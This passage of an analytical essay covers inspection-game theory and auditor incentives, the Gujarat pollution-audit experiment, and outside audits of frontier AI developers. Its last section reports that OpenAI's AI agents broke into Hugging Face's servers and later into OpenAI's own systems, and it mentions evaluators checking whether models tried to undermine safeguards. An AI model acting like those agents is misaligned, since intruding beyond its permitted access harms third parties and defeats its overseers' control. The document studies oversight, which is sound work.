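| Penalty raised to 90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2 | 18 |
| Value of a catch raised to 20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2 | 8 |
| Cost of a visit cut to 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2 | 8 |
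| Detection rate raised to 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2.5 | 10 |

After the penalty went up, the number of violations caught would halve, but more violations would go undetected than before. An official who looked only at the number caught might wrongly conclude that the penalty had worked. Making visits cheaper or catches more valuable would also halve the number caught, but in those cases the developer would be behaving better.

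The heavier penalty does halve the cost of inspection. It would also reduce violations if the inspector kept part of the fine, because *V* would rise with *L*. If a catch were always worth a quarter of the penalty to the inspector, raising the penalty to 90 would reduce the violation rate to about 9%. But an inspector who profits from fines also has a motive to accuse developers falsely.

The sociologist Heiko Rauhut has tested the paradox on people. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), he says it may explain why many field studies fail to find that harsher punishment reduces crime. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (2015), he describes the general rule that when each side is trying to outwit the other, changing one side's incentives affects only what the other side does.

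In the laboratory, heavier punishment led to fewer inspections, as the theory predicts, but it also led to fewer offences. Simulations suggest that this is because people don't work out each other's strategies as fully as the theory assumes. A participant playing a thief steals less when the fine rises, without considering that the inspector will now inspect less often. Frontier developers have lawyers and policy staff, so they may behave more as the theory predicts.

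Real behaviour also may not settle at the equilibrium. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar game in which one AI model checks another's answers during training. They find that the equilibrium is not generally stable, so the players may not stay near it. With human inspectors, periods of lax inspection could end in scandal, followed by crackdowns that fade once developers behave.

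### Fixing the rate in advance

The paradox depends on the inspector being able to inspect less when it expects the developer to comply. If the inspector instead commits publicly to visiting in 41% of periods, whatever it expects to find, cutting corners lowers the developer's average payoff by 0.25 per period, so the developer stays safe. The inspector makes almost as many visits as before, and violations fall from 20% to zero.

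Commitment also restores the ordinary effect of penalties. With *L* at 90, an inspection rate just above 0.2 is enough, so the heavier penalty halves the number of visits without increasing violations. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove a more general version in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, where an authority announces its audit rates before people decide whether to lie to it. In their model, heavier penalties and cheaper audits can only help the authority.

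The promise is hard to keep because an inspector who has deterred every violation spends 0.41 per period on visits and never catches anyone. Each visit looks like a waste, and a budget committee may see it that way too. The promise is more believable if a law fixes the number of inspections, if the money for them cannot be spent on anything else, and if the inspector has to publish how many it made. An outside body could also draw lots to decide whom to inspect. The inspection rate should be public but the dates secret, since American polluters appear to have exploited the published schedule for air monitoring.

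Keeping a promise is valuable because it prevents harm, but the inspector's payoffs don't include that harm. If each violation did 30 units of harm to the public, ending violations would prevent 6 units of harm per period, with inspections that cost 0.41.

### Repeated and targeted inspections

A violation that lasts, or that leaves records, gives an inspector more than one chance to find it. If the inspector has a 50% chance of detecting it on each visit, the chance of discovery is 75% after two visits and 94% after four. If the inspector visits in 40% of quarters, the chance of discovery is 20% in one quarter, 59% over a year and 83% over two years.

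These figures assume that each visit has an independent chance of finding a violation. Suppose instead that inspectors always recognise half of all violations and never the other half, perhaps because they don't know what to look for. The detection rate on the first visit is still 0.5, but ten visits find no more violations than one visit does. A visit from an inspector with different methods would then be more useful than another visit from the same inspector.

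When visits are scarce, spreading them evenly can fail to deter anyone. Suppose there are ten developers like the one above and enough money for three visits per period. If each developer faces a 30% chance of a visit, cutting corners is still profitable and all ten do it. If the inspector instead announces a 42% chance for seven of them, those seven don't cut corners. The other three face no visits and still do, so the inspector should leave out the developers that could do the least harm.

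An inspector could also use developers' records to choose its targets, putting those it catches on a watch list and monitoring them closely. If a clean record gets a developer off the list, it has an extra reason to behave while on it, so the inspector can deter it with fewer visits. But developers want to get off the list partly because they could then cut corners again with little risk of being caught. That may be acceptable for minor offences, but not where one violation could be disastrous.

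There are few enough frontier developers for an inspector to visit all of them, so the harder choice is what to check during a visit. Suppose a developer has made 200 separate claims about its safety work and the inspector can verify 20. If 10 of the claims are false, a random sample will include at least one of them 66% of the time. If only one is false, the sample will miss it 90% of the time, even if it is the most important claim.

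In Das and colleagues' model, the audit rate rises with the amount a developer saves by lying. For example, a developer that has to report each model as high, medium or low risk might save $10 million in safeguards by reporting a high-risk model as medium, and $50 million by reporting it as low. If the penalty is $100 million and the developer keeps what it saved, the inspector has to check more than 10% of the medium reports and more than 50% of the low ones to deter lying. It need not check the high ones, because developers gain nothing by exaggerating the danger. These figures assume that an audit always exposes a lie. If it did so only half the time, the inspector would have to check more than 20% of the medium reports, and checking every low report would only just cancel the expected gain from lying.

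### Paying for catches

A law can set how often inspectors visit, but it can't easily control how hard they look. The obvious remedy is to pay them for results, and the most visible result is finding a violation.

But a count of catches is hard to interpret. Suppose an auditor who examines 10% of companies faces 40 violators and catches 4, while one who examines 80% deters all but 5 violators and also catches 4. A government that pays per catch pays both the same, so an auditor who cares only about money will examine only 10%. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a theoretical paper on delegated monitoring, shows that when several levels of effort produce the same count, the authority can induce only the lowest of them. As a result, a heavier punishment can reduce deterrence.

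*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private auditors to the race model to see which kind of pay works better. Each auditor chooses to be good or poor. A good auditor finds unsafe conduct with probability 0.6, and a poor one never finds any. Being good costs the auditor 1 more, for better tools and staff. Developers know which kind of auditor they have before they decide how to behave, but the government cannot tell good auditors from poor ones. When a good auditor catches an unsafe developer, the developer has to slow down to half the speed of a safe one.

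A flat payment gives auditors no reason to improve, because a poor auditor receives it too and saves the cost of doing good audits. Bova and colleagues compare two alternatives. A bounty pays the auditor only when it catches an unsafe developer. A "vigilant incentive" pays every auditor, but the government takes the money back if the auditor missed a violation. With a payment of 1.2, auditors earn the following.

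| Developers are | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Vigilant, good auditor | Vigilant, poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most, because developers learn to adapt to their auditor. Once they adapt, a good auditor working for a bounty has nobody to catch and loses 1, so it stops investing in quality and the developers go back to cutting corners. A bigger bounty doesn't help. A bounty of 10 would attract good auditors while developers were careless, but those auditors would still lose 1 as soon as the developers adapted. In Bova and colleagues' simulations, developers behave under bounties as they would with no auditors.

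This is worse than in the inspection game, where violations settled at 20%, because developers in this model can see how good their auditor is before they act. If they couldn't, the inspection game's formula implies that a bounty of 10 would hold violations to about 17%. But it is difficult to hide an auditor's quality from the companies it checks, since they see its staff and hear its questions.

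The vigilant payment reverses the outcome in the last row. A good auditor keeps its 1.2 and earns 0.2, while a poor one loses the payment. The condition on the payment, *g*, is

*g* > (extra cost of quality)/(1 − *p*²),

where *p* is a poor auditor's detection rate. If poor auditors never find anything, *g* only has to be above 1. If they find half of all violations, it has to be above 1.33, and the government gets less for its money because good auditors are then a smaller improvement.

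Even so, not every auditor in the simulations becomes good. Once developers are safe out of habit, a poor auditor earns 1.2 and a good one 0.2 (middle row of the table), so auditing standards slip until some developers notice. When developers cut corners whatever their auditor does, good auditors lose money (first row). By the payoffs in the table, *g* would have to be above 2.8 to keep them working hard in that case, but the published version of the paper, *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), reports that 2 is enough.

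That version also tests a mixture of the two kinds of pay. Making 20% of the payment a bounty eliminates the benefit, while making 10% a bounty only weakens it slightly. The difference is whether the remaining vigilant payment covers the cost of quality. With a total payment of 1.2, a 20% bounty leaves 0.96, just below that cost, and a 10% bounty leaves 1.08, just above it. A government that paid 2 in total could make 20% of it a bounty and still cover the cost.

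Bova points out that bounties also tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent violations, especially when there are few real ones, and that a reputation system can act as a bounty without anyone intending it. If auditors win contracts by being known for exposing companies, auditors who quietly deter misconduct will lose business.

Technology companies successfully pay outsiders to report security flaws in their products. But these companies offer the money themselves and suffer little when someone claims it, so they have no reason to hide the flaws.

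### Finding out what the auditor missed

Vigilant pay works only if the government learns about violations that the auditor missed. In the model, it always does. Suppose instead it discovers a miss with probability *m*. A poor auditor then keeps its payment with probability 1 − *m*, and being good is worthwhile only if *g* × *m* is above 1. With a payment of 1.2, the government has to discover more than 83% of misses. If it discovers a third, roughly the share of corporate fraud that comes to light, the payment has to be above 3.

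A government that needs auditors probably can't find most violations by itself. It can compensate by putting more of the auditor's money at risk, for instance by requiring a bond. If the government discovers one in five of the auditor's misses, the payment and the bond together must exceed 5. Bova finds that a large enough penalty for negligent auditors eliminates poor auditing except at the lowest levels of risk. However, a good auditor with a detection rate of 0.6 still misses 40% of violations. If it is penalized heavily for each miss, it may prefer to leave the business, so the penalty should depend on whether it did its work properly.

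The model leaves out a further problem, false alarms. An auditor that loses money only for missing violations can protect itself by accusing everyone. Its pay therefore has to depend on avoiding false accusations as well as missed violations.

### When audits make developers too careful

As in the original race model, strict checking can make developers too careful, which Bova and colleagues call over-regulation. In their model, a detection rate of about 0.6 best aligns developers' behaviour with what is best for them as a group. A much higher rate makes them act safely even where the risk is low. A very large payment to auditors has a similar effect, because auditors keep catching developers where the audits don't deter them.

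On this measure, private auditors do better than a government inspector that always inspects thoroughly. With the same detection rate, the government inspector deters all unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone, which the auditors do not. But it also keeps punishing developers outside the zone, where auditors tend to give up because their work doesn't pay.

That advantage again depends on counting only the developers' own payoffs. Bova and colleagues illustrate over-regulation with language models, assuming that the risk of disaster is around 50% and that skipping safety work makes development four times as fast. At that speed, the dilemma zone starts at a risk of 75%, so in their model a 50% risk of disaster counts as worth taking, though few members of the public would agree.

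Audits improve welfare much more when harm to other people is counted and is as large as 20% of the benefit of having the technology early. Over-regulation then stops being an important concern, and larger payments and higher detection rates become worthwhile. Audits also work better if a disaster at one company hurts all companies, because developers are then easier to deter.

### What happened in Gujarat

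The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples properly would have cost around 40,000 for a typical textile plant. This happened under rules that looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

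The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for half of 473 factories, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the factory | At random, by the researchers |
| Source of payment | The factory | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees, negotiable | 45,000 rupees, fixed |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Unannounced repeat measurements for 20% of readings |
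| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Engineering colleges carried out the repeat measurements, or back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. These colleges never audited the factories they back-checked. Near the end of the second year, they also made surprise back-checks at factories under the usual system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the factories' actual pollution.

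Under the usual system, auditors often reported false readings. For airborne particles, they reported that 73% of factories were just below the legal limit and 7% were above it. The back-checks found 19% just below the limit and 59% above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

The reform reduced such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at factories under the reform than at the others, so the reform didn't work simply by attracting more honest auditors. Some cheating continued, however, and auditors still placed 39% of the factories under the reform just below the particle limit, when the true figure was 14%.

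The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at factories under the reformed audits was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

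The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to be severely punished. The regulator closed factories, threatened to close them or cut off their power and water in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected about one factory in ten. Honest audits changed behaviour where a severe penalty was likely to follow, so a regulator without a record of imposing such penalties should not expect the same result.

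The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The pollution auditors reported at the reformed factories jumped when the accuracy payments began, which is some evidence that paying for accuracy mattered. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If factories could still choose their auditors, back-checks alone would leave auditors wanting a reputation for leniency.

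The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and its benefit at $7,300, but they rely on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does. Two years is also a short time, and they note that the back-checkers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

### Few developers and few auditors

Each part of the Gujarat reform would require something different in frontier AI, because there are a handful of developers and few outsiders can judge their work. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment.

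Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer matters more when each auditor has few clients. In Gujarat, one audit team could serve 15 factories, so it could bear to lose one. An auditor with three developers as clients would lose a third of its business if one left. Paying auditors from a common fund, which developers might be required to support, would remove that threat only if developers had no say in who received the money.

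Random assignment is harder. If only three auditors are competent to examine a developer and one has recently worked for it, the random choice is between the other two, and the developer can prepare for both. Auditors also need time to learn how a complicated company works, so the problems missed by appointing a new one each year might outweigh the gain in independence. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is costly. A fixed term of perhaps three years, which the developer could neither shorten nor renew, would preserve some independence and give the auditor some time to learn about the company.

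A fixed fee has to cover the cost of a thorough audit. Gujarat's reform nearly doubled the going rate. Very rich developers can easily afford the fee, but they can also offer an auditor's staff well-paid jobs, which no audit fee can match. Barring auditors from working for a client for a few years after auditing it would help, though it might also discourage skilled people from becoming auditors.

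With five developers and one audit each per year, back-checking 20% of audits means one back-check a year. The accuracy payments in Gujarat relied on comparing auditors with one another, but a ranking of two or three auditors based on one or two checks would mostly reflect luck. Repeating at least part of every audit would make more sense. The second team should come from outside the pool of auditors, as the engineering colleges did, so that auditors aren't checking colleagues who will later check them.

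A repeat audit also has to examine the same thing as the first. A factory's chimney changes little in ten days, but a developer may have changed its model, its safeguards or its records. The developer would have to preserve the version that the first auditor saw, along with the logs. Two teams can also honestly disagree about whether safety work was adequate, while they are less likely to disagree about a sulphur dioxide reading. Payments for accuracy should therefore depend on checkable facts, such as whether a test took place and whether the report gave its results correctly.

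Planting faults is another way to measure an auditor's work. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by David Rahman in which the authority secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For example, a regulator might arrange for a false entry in a developer's test records. If the regulator planted three faults, an auditor that never finds anything would miss them all, while one with a detection rate of 0.6 would miss all three only 6% of the time. The regulator would know about every miss, which is the information required for vigilant pay. But somebody at the developer would have to help plant the faults and could warn the auditor. An auditor that is good at spotting planted errors may also miss a kind of misconduct that the regulator never thought to imitate.

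Bova's simulations offer little guidance on small markets. Reducing the number of auditors from 50 to 10 made no difference, and reducing the number of developers to 10 made vigilant pay less effective. But in the model, these numbers affect only how strategies spread by imitation. The model doesn't include the power a large client may have over its auditor, or the greater ease with which a few companies can collude.

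A small market may have one advantage. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect a reputation for accuracy, since everyone knows who they are. But they add that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough without oversight. Their main example of biased reporting is the credit rating agencies, which were few, famous and paid by the companies they rated.

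## Outside audits of AI developers

Good pay gives an auditor a reason to look hard, but it doesn't give the auditor access to the evidence. An external auditor of an AI developer is an outside body that checks the developer's safety claims and practices against evidence the developer does not control alone. An auditor in Gujarat could measure what came out of a chimney, but an auditor of an AI developer needs access to computers, records and staff inside the company. So far, the companies have mostly decided how much access to give.

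### What an audit examines

Brundage and colleagues say auditors should verify what a company says about its safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

| Area | Typical evidence | Unsafe conduct it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its answers to test questions, with safeguards on and off | Safeguards that are weaker than the company claims |
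| Test records | Logs, raw results, lists of planned tests | Skipped tests, or a report of only the favourable results |
| Security | Access controls, records of past incidents | Poor protection of the model's weights |
| Decisions | Release checklists, minutes, interviews | A release that broke the company's own policy |
| Internal use | Records of computing power and of who runs which model | Use of unreleased models without safeguards |

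Most outside assessments have relied on public information and released products, which reveal little beyond the first row. Some evaluators get more information. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it the finished model, a version without the usual safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. Such an evaluation can reveal a good deal about a model, but it relies largely on the company's answers for information about the company's conduct.

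Access therefore limits the detection rate, *d*. For an audit, *d* is roughly the product of the share of the company's conduct that the audit covers, the chance that the relevant records reach the auditor, and the chance that the auditor understands them. Suppose these are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Then *d* is about 0.34. An auditor who never misread a record would raise it only to 0.42, while extending the audit to the whole company would raise it to 0.56. Even if every developer had an audit that extensive, 0.56 would fall short of the two-in-three chance of detection needed to deter cheating in the two-developer race, where a developer that was caught lost the prize. The 0.34 is also probably too high, because a developer that knows what the audit leaves out can cut corners there.

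Auditors also need access at the right time. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, could not test whether the final version of the safeguards worked. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that they did. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that this left the public to rely on the company's word.

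### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same reassuring conclusion from very different evidence. To show this difference, Brundage, of the institute AVERI, and his co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level includes the access auditors have at the level below it.

| Level | Length and access | Could reveal | Could not reveal | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
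| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to the model's workings, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across teams | Negligence; selective reporting; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere in the company; hidden training; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years; full access to models, training data and internal messages about safety | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
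| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2 it repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use, but it still assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it. If a developer skips a test because it is short of time, an AAL-2 auditor who asks for the log has a fair chance of noticing, but may well miss it if the developer also writes a false log. Audits at these two levels therefore mainly catch carelessness, and a developer that has calculated that cheating is in its interest may respond by hiding it better. Hiding it risks exposure, however, because it usually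 takes more people, any of whom may reveal it.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 was feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors agreed on methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They said AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon, and they called both dates uncertain. Frontier developers could easily afford the fees, but they are unwilling to open everything to outsiders, and some of the technology, such as tamper-proof records of what computers were used for, is still missing.

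The table reports expert judgements of *d*, which nobody has measured at any of these levels. Several of the experts work for organisations that carry out such assessments. Experience with financial audits also suggests treating these judgements with caution. Auditors check the accounts of every large American public company each year under detailed rules, yet only about a third of corporate frauds come to light.

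### When tests miss a danger

Even when a developer is honest and gives an auditor full access to a model, the auditor can reach the wrong answer because the tests are too weak. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this problem in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*.

They place AI systems on a single scale of danger, which in their examples runs from 0 to 10. Each test looks for danger at some point on the scale, and the evaluator reports the highest level at which a test finds any. Test sensitivity, *k*, is the rate at which the tests pick up danger on a given stretch of the scale. If *k* is the same everywhere, the probability that the evaluator's estimate is more than *x* levels too low is

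e^(−*kx*).

Where sensitivity varies, *kx* becomes the total sensitivity between the estimated and true danger levels. The model assumes that tests never give false alarms, so the estimate can only be too low. For all but the least dangerous systems, it is too low by about 1/*k* on average. The average error is half a level at a sensitivity of 2 and two levels at a sensitivity of 0.5.

Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model at level 5 or above. The table gives the probability that its tests place a more dangerous model below level 5.

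| Test sensitivity | True level 6 | True level 7 | True level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 14% | 2% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.5 throughout | 61% | 37% | 8% |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 61% | 55% | 41% |

With a sensitivity of 0.5, the average estimate for a model at level 6 is about 4.1, so the company would usually conclude that it had some room to spare.

Weak tests also delay discovery. If models become one level more dangerous in each period, the more sensitive tests detect that a model has crossed the threshold after half a period on average, and the less sensitive ones after one and a half. When sensitivity drops above level 6, as in the last row, the tests miss about four in ten crossings. The average delay falls to about 1.3 periods because it includes only the crossings that the tests eventually detect.

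Bova and colleagues expect such a drop because competition leaves developers less time and money for new tests. The early tests work well until models outgrow them, and the error then rises suddenly, just when people have come to trust the results. They advise dividing the budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for much higher levels. All the numbers are illustrative, and a single scale of danger is a great simplification. They also looked at published evaluations by two testing organisations, METR and Apollo Research, and found it hard to infer a sensitivity from either.

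Missing a danger is a different failure from missing misconduct. The developer with a model at level 6 may have run every test it promised and reported the results truthfully. Punishing it would achieve nothing, because the remedy is a better test. Missed dangers also tend to surface as models improve, since more of the existing tests apply. Evidence of misconduct usually becomes harder to find as companies delete logs and staff leave. The developer also learns from each unpunished violation that cheating is safe.

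The two failures overlap when a developer chooses weak tests to save money. An auditor that checks only whether the developer ran the tests and reported the scores correctly would approve a developer with a sensitivity of 0.5 as readily as one with a sensitivity of 2. The auditor also has to ask how likely the tests were to find the danger if it existed.

### Gaming a regular audit

An audit soon goes out of date because developers keep changing their models and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to monitor continuously. But a company that faces the same auditor repeatedly can learn how to handle that auditor.

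Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a company that reports some measure of its performance in each of 12 rounds and an auditor that checks some of the reports against the truth. The company can avoid detection by misreporting in rounds that the auditor doesn't check, or by supplying so little evidence that the exaggeration falls within the margin of error.

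As an example of the second method, suppose a safeguard blocks 50% of attacks and the company reports 55%. If the report covers 1,000 attempted attacks, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the auditor flags the difference. With only 100 attempts, the margin is about 10 points, and the auditor does not flag it.

Each method needs its own remedy. A minimum sample size deals with thin evidence but doesn't prevent exaggeration in unchecked rounds. The auditor can check more often after a suspicious report, but a company that knows the regular audit dates will be honest then and never arouse suspicion. A random schedule helps only if it stays secret. If the auditor checks 4 of 12 rounds and the company knows which, it can exaggerate in the other 8 without risk. If it doesn't know and exaggerates in any 3 rounds, the auditor has about a 75% chance of checking at least one of them.

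Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. Burnat and Davidson found that a statistical correction limited these but could delay the discovery of real misreporting. They simulated companies in settings loosely based on European rules for online platforms, so their results can show which loopholes exist but not how often companies use them. The American air-monitoring data are better evidence that companies use loopholes.

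### Arrangements in December 2026

Outside audits of frontier developers currently depend on the developers' promises. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of oversight. The company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator checks this again, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding.

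The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

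The companies will choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. The auditor's task is also fairly narrow, since it has to assess whether the company's controls work as intended. The audit might never examine a decision to halve the testing time before a release.

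Some companies have promised more than the accord requires. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Six days after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the first partner. Accenture, a consulting company, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards through Faculty, its AI business. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to watch models during training, follow decisions about their release, talk to staff and verify that the company keeps its commitments. It admits that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

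Anthropic pays Accenture directly for in-house safety evaluation, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. METR, which also works inside Anthropic, instead uses its own funds and takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that METR had begun to receive employee-like access by 15 October and will publish the results of its risk assessments.

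OpenAI signed agreements with four research groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, on 16 November. Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine, among other things, whether models have tried to undermine their developer's safeguards and whether anyone would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

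The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the four groups but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can interview and can withhold information on grounds of security, trade secrets or technical difficulty. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

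From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflict of interest, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). It must assess the company's internal controls and whether the company substantially complies with the act, which includes following its own safety framework. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) explains that the law covers any large developer whose models people in Illinois can use, so it will reach all the leading companies. Mondaq calls this the first audit requirement for such developers, but WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026)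 says that New York already required a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to fall under its law.

The public will see a summary and a redacted report. Lawyers disagree about what the state will see. The article cited above says that officials receive the redacted version, while The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says they receive the full one. If officials receive only the redacted version, they can hardly act on findings the company has blacked out. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which makes them about as weak a deterrent as California's.

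### The investigation at OpenAI

After its models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, into its offices to study what had happened. Their report shows how much outsiders can learn when a developer sets the terms of their access, and what those terms can prevent them from learning.

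Hugging Face, rather than the outside investigators, detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's governance. OpenAI had already had a warning when an outage on 4 July led it to open a security investigation. It paused some of its tests, then approved a restart on 7 July, days before the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives these dates, and its information about the pause came from OpenAI. The investigation added a far more detailed account of what the models had done and why.

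OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days at the end of July. They received about 285 transcripts, each recording one AI agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice in August and gave them a second, broader set of 1,196 transcripts. Over six days, they also studied a large file of the agents' messages and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Cotra as saying their view of the incident "changed in big ways" during those days. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have published a less accurate report without knowing it.

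They also tested whether OpenAI had given them everything relevant. They drew 100 messages at random from the message file and looked for the matching action in the transcripts. From the matches, they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any auditor with a second set of records can use this method to check the records a company chose to provide, although in this case both sets came from OpenAI.

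The researchers could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems. They could not rule out that someone or something had altered the records before they received them. The records contained far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time.

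Before the visits, METR had said that a proper investigation requires, among other things, permission to run the models involved and to analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues received neither permission for the main model.

OpenAI also set the scope, limiting the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions, nearly all about the models' behaviour. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its response. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of the affair and "arguably not even the most important parts".

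For detecting unsafe conduct, these exclusions matter more than the missing data. OpenAI's staff had decided how to test a model of unknown ability, how closely to supervise it and how soon to resume after the first warning. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI must answer for exactly these decisions, and California is suing the company over some of them. The investigation was not designed to find out whether OpenAI had cut corners, so the lack of a finding on this is not evidence in the company's favour.

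OpenAI had considerable control over publication too. It could remove any information that was not already public, except the researchers' description of the terms of their work. The researchers negotiated wording to mark the cuts, and stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text said so. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the researchers changed some of its emphasis and tone in response. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgements during drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

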